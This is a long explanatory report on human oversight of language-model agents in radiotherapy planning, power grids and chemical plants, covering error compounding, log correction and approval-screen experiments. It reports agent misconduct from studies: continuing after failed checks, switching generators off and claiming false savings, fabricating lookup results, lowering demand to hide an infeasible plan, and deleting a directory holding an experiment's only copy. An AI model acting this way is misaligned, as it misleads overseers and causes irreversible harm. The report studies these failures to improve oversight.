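Giving a model a stop action and an instruction to use it doesn't guarantee that it will notice the problem either. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed the essential tools from 1,036 tasks and told nine models to reply with a stop signal if they lacked the tools they needed. The best, GPT-5.5, still carried on in 23.5% of cases. Having one model plan the steps and another carry them out reduced the average from 54.6% to 17.5%. This fits with OpenGray, where the separate review also did better, although missing tools are a different problem from conflicting goals.

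A simple rule might have been enough for SAGE. None of the 35 successful runs needed more than four dose calculations, so a program that escalated after four failed calculations would have interrupted none of them. It would have stopped all four unsuccessful runs and saved 22 of their 38 calculations. This threshold was chosen after the fact from only 39 runs, so a hospital would need to test it on new patients. The program should count dose calculations rather than attempts, because in six of the successful runs the software failed to copy the plan at least once and used up an attempt without producing a dose.

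Escalation also matters because a physicist can't catch every error in a finished plan. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, asked five medical physicists to review 20 automated prostate plans, four of which had the wrong margin (the extra tissue treated around the target to allow for movement and small errors). Two physicists missed all four errors. The other three caught them all but also flagged many correct plans, and even the most accurate of the three accepted only 63% of the correct ones. The faulty plans met their dose goals for the target as entered, so the dose figures didn't reveal the error. All five physicists worked at the same hospital, but the result is still a good reason to check margins when someone enters them. Court and colleagues are updating their own software to include default margins and an alert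 when someone changes them.

An escalation gives the physicist a specific question to answer if the reason is right. OpenGray's smaller language model, Ministral 3 8B, often escalated for the wrong reason. Its single review stopped 6 of the 20 attempts at shared-tissue conflicts, and none of the six explanations mentioned the mandible. A physicist who followed them would have looked in the wrong place. For the patient with 631 shared voxels, a useful message would give that number, the 289 that the two goals together allow, and the two dose limits. The doctor could then decide whether to accept a lower dose in part of the target or a higher one in the mandible.

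## Acting on a physical system: agents for power grids and process plants

A physicist can spend an hour on a radiotherapy plan because the treatment hasn't started. A power grid or chemical plant keeps running, and a fault can get worse while someone decides what to do. Researchers have so far tested language-model agents for these systems mainly in simulation, where a wrong action damages nothing.

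### What a grid operator optimises

Suppose plants A and B are power stations and a town needs 100 MW. With the earlier limits and costs, the cheapest plan is still 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, at a cost of 620. But A's power reaches the town over two identical lines, which normally carry 30 MW each and can carry up to 40 MW each. If one fails, the other has to carry all 60 MW, which is 50% above its limit. An operator who wants the grid to withstand the loss of a line therefore runs A at 40 MW and B at 60 MW, and pays 680. This follows what engineers call the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component.

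A real grid has many more lines, and nobody can choose which of them the power takes. AC optimal power flow is the optimisation model that sets each generator's output at the lowest total cost while obeying the physics. At every bus, a junction where lines, generators or customers connect, the power has to satisfy

*P*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ Σⱼ *V*ⱼ (*G*ᵢⱼ cos *θ*ᵢⱼ + *B*ᵢⱼ sin *θ*ᵢⱼ).

*P*ᵢ is the net power entering the grid at bus *i*, the *V*s are voltages, *θ*ᵢⱼ is the difference in voltage angle between buses *i* and *j*, and *G* and *B* come from the electrical properties of the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which helps to hold voltages steady. Because these equations link the buses, a change at one generator shifts flows across the network. The equations make the problem hard to solve, so solvers often find a plan that no small change can improve, but do not prove that no better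 plan exists.

Delay does more harm here than it does with a purchase order, because an overloaded line keeps heating up while the operator reads about the problem. If protective equipment disconnects the line, its power moves to other lines and may overload those too. Nobody can undo a blackout or a burnt-out transformer, whereas a planner can usually cancel an order. A check therefore has to come before the action and finish early enough for the action to prevent the damage.

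### GridMind: analysis only

An engineer using GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, types a request such as "Solve IEEE 118", where IEEE 118 is a standard test network with 118 buses. The language model chooses a tool, a solver does the calculation, a program checks the result, and the language model writes the answer. GridMind doesn't control any equipment. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) report that all six language models they tested solved this network in every run.

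The models agreed less on which outages matter most. Five of them named the same five components and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini named a slightly different five and reported a worst overload of 165%. The researchers had no reference answer to compare these with. In a printed transcript, the agent tested 186 single outages on the same network and reported only voltage problems, with no overloads. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 137% result, and an engineer would normally see only one of these answers.

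The transcript also shows the agent continuing its work after a check found a problem. The network needed 4,242 MW, but the generators' total was 3,868 MW, a gap of 374 MW. GridMind's stated tolerance is far below 1 MW. The cause was probably harmless, but the agent hadn't established that. The paper lists 54 generators for this network and the agent counted 53, so the total may have left one out. A program rated the solution 7.2 out of 10, and the agent asked the engineer to look into the gap but went on to analyse outages and recommend new equipment.

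Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose a stricter rule. The system reports a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. Otherwise, the system makes a limited number of repair attempts or returns a failure message. Under this rule, GridMind would have stopped at the 374 MW gap. Operators would have to expect such messages fairly often, since the researchers' own agent for diagnosing outages repaired only 17 of 39 cases.

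### Grid-Agent: actions on a simulated grid

Grid-Agent carries out its own plan, but only on a simulated copy of the grid (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025, *Grid-Agent*). The researchers gave it networks with overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits or buses cut off from supply. The language model may operate switches, place batteries or cut customers' load, with instructions to prefer them in that order. A power-flow program applies the actions to the copy, and a validator then checks whether the violations have gone and any new ones have appeared. If the plan hasn't helped, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and the language model tries again.

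| | GridMind | Grid-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The engineer asks, and the language model chooses the analysis and makes recommendations | The language model writes a list of control actions |
| What validates | Checks on convergence, power balance and operating limits | A new power-flow analysis after the actions |
| What the system can undo | Changes to the model, using a log | Changes to the simulated copy |
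| Whether a person approves | The engineer decides what to do with the answer | The paper describes no approval step |
| Test networks | IEEE networks with up to 300 buses | IEEE 30-bus, IEEE 69-bus and a European medium-voltage network |
| Result | All six models solved the 118-bus network | Four models fixed every scenario, and two small ones fixed 63% and 44% |

A copy of the network is easy to restore, but on a real grid customers might already have lost power before the operator could close a switch again. The order of the actions matters too. If a plan opens one line and then closes its replacement, the final state is fine, but customers at the far end have no supply between the two steps. Grid-Agent's printed procedure analyses the network after each action to see whether it can stop early. A validator for live use would also need to reject any plan with an unsafe intermediate step.

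The simulation also makes some actions look faster than they are. The fastest language model fixed a scenario in under six seconds on average, but no control room can install a battery at a new point on the network in that time. The published procedure also has no separate step that alerts an operator when the attempts run out. It returns the network and an explanation, just as it does after a success. Zhang and colleagues describe Grid-Agent as an exploration rather than a finished product, so these gaps aren't surprising, but someone would have to close them before live use.

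### Many simulations and one operator

Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, argue that parallel computing has sped up grid calculations so much that human decisions are now the main bottleneck. Their system, AgentiGrid, uses a language model to choose the next simulation. In one mode, the model proposes two to eight variants, the computer runs them in parallel, and the model picks one to continue from. The language model was the slow part in the paper's tests of this mode. It takes 20 to 30 seconds to reply, while a simulation takes about 0.02 seconds, so eight variants take little longer than one. The paper includes no timings of engineers, so the claim that human decisions are the main bottleneck is plausible but unmeasured.

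An operator can pause a search between steps or add a directive, which the language model receives with its next prompt. The new directive can join the earlier ones or replace them all. Replacing them is risky because an operator who types "look at the northern lines instead" could also delete an earlier directive to keep voltages above a certain level. The interface should therefore show which directives a replacement will remove.

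Konjicija and Peleš gave four language models the same instructions and tested them on three tasks with a synthetic 200-bus network. One task was to reduce costs by adjusting generator output, which was already optimal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead switched generators off and reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9%. The network had plenty of spare capacity running, but switching it off is a different decision from adjusting output, because that capacity also protects the grid if another generator fails. A manager who compared only the savings would have preferred the two wrong answers, while an operator who saw "generator 12: on → off" in a list of changes could have stopped the search after one step.

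The agents also had to find the most critical lines. All four models named the line from a nuclear plant. Losing that line would raise costs by 21.6%. Losing either of two other lines would leave no feasible plan, which can mean a blackout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed both and the other three models each missed one, so agreement between the models would not have revealed the second. The network has 246 branches (lines and transformers), few enough for an ordinary program to test the loss of each one and give the language model a complete list to explain.

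AgentiGrid also lets the language model change voltage limits and line ratings, and then checks for violations against the changed values. This is useful for studying the effect of a stronger line. But a search could end without violations because the agent had relaxed a limit, so the report should also include a count of violations against the original limits.

### Recovering from a fault in a process plant

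Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built an agent system that responds to equipment faults. They tested it on two simulated plants, one that mixes liquids in four tanks and one with a chemical reactor that needs cooling. The system works in six steps, and only the planning and action agents depend on a language model.

1. A monitoring program detects the fault and identifies it.
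2. The planning agent reads a map of the plant's permitted states and chooses a route from the faulty state to a working one.
3. The action agent turns the route into commands, such as starting a pump or lowering the flow into the reactor.
4. The simulation agent tries the commands on a simulated plant with the same fault.
5. The validation agent, which relies mainly on fixed rules, checks the result against safety limits, interlocks (locks that block dangerous combinations of settings) and the time allowed for recovery.
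6. If a check fails, the reprompting agent tells the planning or action agent what to correct.

The table gives the number of runs in which the language model produced an acceptable action within the allowed number of corrections, which was five for the reactor.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant, five kinds of fault | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Reactor, deposits reduce cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
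| Reactor, pump weakens | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper gives a total of 60 runs for the mixing plant, but its rows add up to 50. Both language models are small and old, and newer ones would probably need fewer corrections.

With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run and then succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini recovered in none of the six runs that needed a correction, and its other runs succeeded immediately. In the mixing plant, GPT-4o-mini performed worst with a weakened pump. The percentages imply that nine of ten runs needed a correction and four of those recovered. The action agent always started the equipment it needed, but it often also switched on the weakened main pump, even though the planning agent had chosen a route around it. Feedback therefore fixes some mistakes but doesn't help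 much when the language model keeps misreading the situation.

Nine of the 60 reactor runs ended without an acceptable action from the language model. When the corrections run out, a fixed control policy that needs no language model takes over. Vyas and colleagues count these runs as failures even if the plant keeps working, because they wanted to measure the language model. A plant manager would also want to know how well the fallback worked, but the paper reports only that the plant may remain operational.

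No person approves an action before it takes effect. In one run with deposits in the cooling system, the agent lowered the temperature by reducing the flow into the reactor, which also reduced production. The response was reasonable, but reducing production is also a business decision.

### What a simulation can prove

Suppose a reactor produces 4 kW of heat for every litre per minute of feed, and in the simulation its cooling system can remove 80 kW. At 25 litres per minute, the reactor produces 100 kW and heats up. The agent proposes 18 litres per minute, which produces 72 kW. The validator runs the simulation, finds that the temperature falls and approves the change. This shows that the change keeps the simulated reactor within its temperature limit. But if deposits have reduced the real cooling capacity to 60 kW, the real reactor keeps heating up.

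A more cautious validator would test each proposal under a range of conditions. If engineers think the cooling could be from 55 to 80 kW, the proposal has to work at 55 kW, so the feed can't exceed 13.75 litres per minute. Vyas and colleagues suggest such checks for plants that differ from their simulation, but they didn't test the checks.

The simulation also needs to include the right fault. In the experiments, the monitoring program supplied it, and the researchers acknowledge that a simulator can't test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled. Measurements after the action can reveal some of these errors. If the simulation predicted that the temperature would fall within a minute and it hasn't, something in the model is wrong and the fallback should take over.

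A validator can't check whether the goal is right either. At 13 litres per minute, the reactor processes about half as much feed as before. Shutting off the feed would keep it cooler still. How much production to give up depends on stock, customers and whether another reactor can make up the difference. Someone with authority over production has to decide that, either in advance or when the fault occurs.

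### Official guidance

Operational technology (OT) means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI can be unreliable and can make up plausible information. Safety here means physical safety. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

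The guidance leaves more room for other decisions. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to ensure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also encourages them to send data out of the control network for the AI to use, instead of giving the AI permanent access. GridMind and AgentiGrid fit this advice if engineers use them for studies. The fault-recovery system is harder to classify. A language model proposes the new flow, but fixed rules determine whether it is acceptable. This may satisfy the advice on safety decisions, but on a live plant the system would still be controlling equipment without a person in the loop. (The EU AI Act also creates legal duties for some AI systems in critical infrastructure.)

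In May 2026, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, published an alert and a guideline on data centres and similar large users of electricity. Neither concerns agents that help to run the grid. The guideline is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load*, 2026). The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies, which had until 3 August to respond (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026*, 2026).

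These documents are still relevant to oversight because they show how little time an operator may have. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disappeared within seconds, which can be too fast for operators to respond.

### Approval when seconds matter

A language model is usually too slow for such events as well. Grid-Agent's fastest model needed nearly six seconds, and the reactor runs took 43 to 52 seconds on average. The first response therefore has to come from conventional automation, with settings that engineers approved in advance. An agent can then help plan the recovery over the following minutes, when an operator may have time to read its proposal.

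When there isn't time for a person to approve each action, people can approve a set of actions beforehand. The set should depend on the situation. In the mixing plant, a program could have allowed only the equipment on the chosen route, which would have prevented the use of the weakened pump. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) uses such a list for solver settings in a system that schedules generators. A program checks the language model's choices and returns to cautious defaults if anything is wrong.

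The same system gives the language model more freedom over the optimisation model. If no schedule is feasible, the language model can propose changes to the data or constraints for up to five rounds. One of those changes could lower the reserve, the spare capacity that covers a sudden failure. The system compares the finished schedule with the user's request, which may catch such a change, but the paper doesn't describe a person approving the changes. The language model should not be allowed to change reserve requirements or safety limits, even when doing so would produce a feasible schedule.

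Permitted actions also need limits on size. Grid-Agent's formulation limits the share of load that the agent may cut at each bus, but not the total. Suppose the limit is 20% and ten buses each have a demand of 10 MW. The agent could cut 2 MW at each bus, or 20 MW in total, without exceeding any single limit. With a second limit of 5 MW on the total, the agent would have to ask an operator before cutting more. The second limit should cover a period of time, so that the agent can't cut 5 MW every minute.

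Even when there is time to ask for confirmation, the system needs a default action in case nobody answers. Pausing is safe for a purchase order, but a reactor with too little cooling keeps heating up. A confirmation step for the reactor could show the proposed flow, the predicted temperature and a 30-second countdown. If the countdown ends without an answer, the system should use the fixed fallback rather than the agent's proposal.

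The fallback needs its own tests, with the agent switched off. CISA warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. An agent that handles most faults well would also leave operators with fewer chances to practise, so they would need regular drills running the plant without it.

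## How errors compound: a study of 95 failed agent runs

An error in a plan can pass from one handoff to the next without a warning sign like the high temperature reading from an overheating reactor. By the time a customer notices the error, the agent may have based several later decisions on it.

### The arithmetic of six handoffs

If each of the six handoffs succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six succeed is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With a 98% success rate, it is 89%. In general, *N* independent steps that each succeed with probability *p* all succeed with probability *p*ᴺ. A closed loop repeats the six handoffs in every cycle, so four weekly plans involve 24 of them. The chance of a month without an error is 29% if each handoff succeeds 95% of the time, and 62% if each succeeds 98% of the time.

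*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to work out how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to a given level. For a chance of one half, this is ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*, or about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. A small gain in accuracy therefore allows a much longer run.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Agents do correct some errors, especially those that crash the code, so the formula can underestimate the chance of a correct final result. But it gives only the chance of making no errors, and leaves out how an error affects later steps.

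### How one mistake leads to another

The simplest effect is that an early error carries through to later steps. If the agent gives plant A the wrong limit, the solver uses that limit correctly and returns the wrong plan. Sinha and colleagues suspected that language models also make new mistakes more often after seeing their own earlier ones, and tested for this effect, which they call self-conditioning.

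In this test, a language model received a dictionary that gave each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, the best of the seven small and medium-sized models tested had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

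The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. To count only new errors, they marked an answer as right if the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Even very large models, which were almost perfect after a correct history, got worse after a faulty one.

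Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, did much better. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. A planning agent can't always ignore its earlier answers, because this week's model starts from last week's limits. Asking the models to check their previous answers was less effective, since the checking used up context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

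Newer studies also suggest that errors lead to more errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers in the context of seven openly available models and found that more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for each step of real agent runs. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference probably comes from hard tasks, which produce more errors at every step, so the labels alone can't show that one error caused the next.

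Agents also recover from some errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at pairs of errors within a run and found that agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors when they were the same type as the earlier one, but from only 47.5% when they were a different type.

Retrying helps less than the simple formula predicts if the failed attempt stays in the agent's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this with a higher error rate for the retry. Suppose the error rate per step is 5% on the first attempt and 10% on the second. A six-step task then succeeds 74% of the time on the first attempt and 53% of the time on the retry. Two attempts together give an 88% chance of success, compared with 93% if the error rate had stayed at 5%. Both figures assume the agent notices that the first attempt failed.

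### From "cut A to 50" to a saving of 10

Suppose the current plan for the two plants makes 60 units at A and 40 at B, at a cost of 620. The planner types "Cut A to 50" and expects 50 units from each plant, which would cost 650, but the agent misreads one word of the instruction.

1. It takes the request to mean "cut A *by* 50".
2. It changes A's limit from 60 to 10.
3. The solver reports that the model is infeasible, because the plants can now make only 80 of the 100 units needed.
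4. The agent lowers demand to 80, one of several repairs that would have made the model feasible. The solver returns 10 units from A and 70 from B, at a cost of 610, with the status "optimal".
5. The agent compares 610 with 620, announces a saving of 10 and places the orders.
6. Both plants deliver exactly what the plan asked for. The agent records a successful week and keeps the new limit and the new demand.

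Customers are 20 units short. The agent made a wrong decision when it read the request and another when it lowered demand, and its announcement left out the shortage. The solver and both plants worked correctly. This chain of errors doesn't depend on self-conditioning, so a thinking model could produce it too.

Agents do misread short instructions in this way. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told to change the permissions on a set of files "except those of mine" and changed them on all the files.

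The infeasible result was a chance to catch the mistake. With A at 50 and B at 70, the company can make 120 units, so the planner's request could not have caused a shortage. The agent treated the result as an obstacle and removed it. Rahman and colleagues found a more destructive example, in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as a success.

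The error can also outlast its cause. Suppose the planner later writes, "A is back to 60". The agent restores A's limit, but demand in the model is still 80. The new plan makes 60 units at A and 20 at B for 460. This looks like an even larger saving, but customers are still 20 units short.

The table shows what a person would see at each of the six places in the loop.

| Place | What the person would see | Would it expose the error? |
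|---|---|---|
| Confirming the restated request | "A's new limit is 10" | Yes, because the planner asked for 50 |
| Approving a model change | A's limit 60 → 10, then demand 100 → 80 | Yes, if the repair also needs approval |
| Reviewing the plan | 10 from A, 70 from B, cost 610, optimal | Only if the planner compares 80 units with the 100 needed |
| Authorising the commit | An order to B for 70 units | Perhaps, if the planner expected an order for 50 |
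| Monitoring with power to stop | Both plants delivering as planned | Not until customers complain |
| Auditing afterwards | "Cut A to 50" beside a limit of 10 | Yes, but customers have already gone short |

The misreading is easiest to catch when the agent restates the request, provided that the agent includes the resulting limit. "Cut A by 50, correct?" differs from the planner's message by one short word, and a busy planner could easily agree to it. This confirmation can't cover the agent's later cut in demand, so that repair needs a separate confirmation.

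A reviewer who looked only at the status and the cost would have approved the plan. The solver had found the cheapest way to supply 80 units and, as after the fire, the model included no cost for lost sales.

The saving should still have prompted questions, because tightening a limit can never lower the minimum cost. If the planner asks only for less capacity and the plan gets cheaper, something else in the model must have changed. An ordinary program could apply this test to every request, but it would miss some cases. If the agent had capped A at 15 and lowered demand to 85, the plan would have cost 635, more than the original 620, and would have passed the test. Comparing the units supplied with the original demand would catch both cases.

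### Where the errors entered

In November 2026, four researchers at Villanova University published *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which traced errors through 95 failed runs from two public collections. In each run, several language models with different roles had worked together on a task. For every run, the researchers set out to record where the error entered, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it, whether it was noticed, what the response was and which controls could have caught it.

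A language model, Claude, read the runs and filled in all the records. The study does not measure how often human annotators would agree with them, but it compares 88 of the runs with earlier labels, in which people had marked the step that decided the failure. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. It placed the start earlier than the label in 37 runs, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption before an agent acted on it. The broad finding that errors start early is therefore fairly believable, though any single record could be wrong.

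In the runs with human labels, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup result for a search that no agent had carried out. In one system, a fifth of the failures began when the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the team worked on the wrong question, much as the solver worked on a limit of 10.

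In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. The agents did not use that evidence in 88% of those runs. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs contained a response, usually a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same mistaken belief. The cut in demand is a response of this kind because it removes the infeasible status but leaves A's limit at 10.

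The study included only failed runs. If an agent had fully removed its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out, so the result doesn't mean that agents never repair their mistakes. Agents may also overlook evidence in successful runs, and without a comparison, we can't tell from the 72% how well overlooked evidence predicts failure.

Some of the errors came from the software around the agents. In one part of the collections, a content filter at the model provider stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding program printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attributed 21 of these 25 failures to a different agent. The researchers found these cases with a simple text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. An operational log should record which component produced each number, because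 a planner would otherwise question the agent about a figure it never wrote.

### Which controls could have reached them

For each run, Claude also judged which controls would have had access to both the evidence and the faulty part of the system. The table gives the main results, with an example of how each control could apply to the two plants.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | In the two-plant example |
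|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 70 of 95 (74%) | Compares the planner's "to 50" with the limit of 10 |
| A task contract fixed at the start | 64 of 95 (67%) | Requires 100 units, so the agent can't lower demand |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 41 of 95 (43%) | Looks up A's capacity in the plant's own system |
| A rule for when to stop | 38 of 95 (40%) | Stops the agent when no plan is feasible |
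| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 of 95 (38%) | Finds no source for a demand of 80 |
| Human review | 31 of 95 (33%) | Compares the units planned with the units needed |

Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough to recover 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

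The researchers did not run any of these controls. The 74% for an independent judge means that the evidence was available, but a judge would still have to find it among hundreds of steps. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading language models on that task. The best identified the first mistake in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained for the purpose did better. The study of 95 runs also can't show how often a judge would raise false alarms, because it contains no successful runs.

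A judge adds little if it relies on the same information as the planner. Suppose the planner and the judge each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. But if both read the agent's summary, the judge might miss 80% of the errors the planner misses, and 16% of all errors would get through. In the two-plant example, a judge that read only "optimal, saving 10" would probably approve the plan for the same reason the planner did. The judge needs the planner's original message and the old model.

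The low figure for human review, 33%, is weak evidence of how well a planner would do at the commit step. The runs involved no people, so Claude estimated what an imaginary reviewer would have noticed. Most tasks were factual questions or programming problems, and a reviewer would often have had to repeat the research to spot the error, whereas a planner already knows that customers need 100 units. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so there was almost never an order or payment for a person to authorise.

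The task contract is the easiest of these controls to apply to planning. The planner can state at the start that all 100 units must ship, and a validator can enforce this. The contract wouldn't detect the wrong limit for A, but it would stop the agent from hiding the consequences. The agent would have to report that it had no feasible plan, and the planner would then probably ask why.

Wang and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how much finding and removing errors helps. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If nobody removes errors, only about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step also brings a 25% chance of finding and removing an existing error, about six in ten survive. To get the same improvement through prevention alone, the agent would have to reduce its error rate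 from 3% to about 0.6%. The probabilities are only illustrative, but the comparison suggests that companies should measure how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

### Correcting the agent's history

Once someone finds the wrong limit, they have to correct the optimisation model and decide what to do with the agent's log, which the agent reads before its next action. Language models tend to repeat mistakes they can see, so removing the mistakes from the log might help. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens if the log changes but the underlying error remains.

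The researchers used 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid and still had other values to fill in. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, with different versions of the history. The researchers checked up to three of the entries that still needed correct values. With the history unchanged, the models got 50% of these right. When the history falsely showed that the agent had already entered the correct value, the figure fell to 44%. When the researchers left the mistake visible and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right. With a note of the same length but no useful information, they got 51% right.

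In the two-plant example, the harmful edit would be to write "A's limit set to 50" in the log while the model still contains 10. The planner should correct the model first, then add a note saying what was wrong. The note should mention both changes. Most of the benefit in the experiment came from the entry that the note named, so a note about A's limit alone might not prompt the agent to restore demand to 100. The experiment doesn't show whether the notes worked because they were true or because they appeared to come from the user, but this advice holds either way.

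A second experiment, with simulated everyday apps, covered actions that change something outside the agent. After an agent had changed a database, the researchers varied whether the change was really there and whether the confirmation message was true. If the change was missing, a false message of success reduced the share of completed tasks to 28%, compared with 45% after a true message of failure. A false message of failure caused a different problem. In tasks where the agent had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again 51% of the time, compared with 4% after a true message of success. (The failure message also stated explicitly that no data had changed, which may explain part of the effect.)

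If the entry had been an order to plant B for 50 units, B could have received it twice. The same could happen after someone restores the agent to an earlier state, because its log would no longer contain an order that B had already received. Before the agent tries again, a program should check B's order book for the first order.

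## What an approver needs to see: an experiment with four approval screens

The planner who typed "Cut A to 50" could still have stopped the order to plant B, but a screen showing only "Order 70 units from B. Approve?" would have given them little reason to. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of such a screen matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions that an agent proposed in office tasks involving email, shared documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the proposed actions would have broken a restriction that the user had set at the start.

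### The same request on four screens

In the paper's main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains raw invoice rows, which nobody could tell from the request alone.

The researchers tested four screens, each with a different group of 20 people.

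- The short prompt describes the action in a few words.
- The exact-action screen adds the details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log screen adds the user's original instructions and a full record of the agent's steps in time order.
- The consequence screen contains the same facts as the log screen but connects them. Just above the buttons, it states that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.

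| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People could have avoided every unsafe approval by rejecting everything, so the rate of legitimate approvals matters too. It was about six percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the short prompt, while the rate of unsafe approvals was about 31 points lower.

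### More facts or better organisation

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the short prompt and the log screen. The paper doesn't give a margin of error for this difference, but chance is unlikely to explain one this large. The extra reading more than doubled the time per decision, and people rated the work much more demanding.

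The log and consequence screens contain the same facts, so the further drop of 8.3 points in unsafe approvals must come from better organisation or from chance. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers estimated the effect at −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. That range runs from nearly 20 fewer unsafe approvals per hundred unsafe requests to about four more, so the result is promising but doesn't establish that the consequence screen is safer than the log. The effect on legitimate approvals is just as unclear (−1.7 points, from −10.9 to 7.5).

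The consequence screen saved about five seconds per decision, though the interval only just excludes zero. However, faster review isn't always more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a new way of displaying an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but did not clearly make their judgements more accurate. It also made them more confident, even when they had accepted a wrong answer. A company testing its own approval screen should therefore plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch, because how confident reviewers say they feel could be misleading.

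### A screen for approving a changed plan

Hossain and colleagues based the consequence screen on four design principles. The table shows how they apply to the plan produced after the agent misread the request "Cut A to 50" and set A's limit to 10.

| Principle | What the planner would see |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | Your request: "Cut A to 50". Your standing rule: all 100 units must ship. |
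| Show the exact action | Order from A: 60 → 10 units. Order from B: 40 → 70 units. |
| State the combined consequence | This plan supplies 80 of the 100 units customers need. It costs 10 less than the current plan, which supplies all 100. |
| Make every claim checkable | The agent changed A's limit from 60 to 10. The solver then found no feasible plan. The agent changed demand from 100 to 80. |

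The request has to appear in the planner's own words, because a paraphrase could repeat the agent's misreading.

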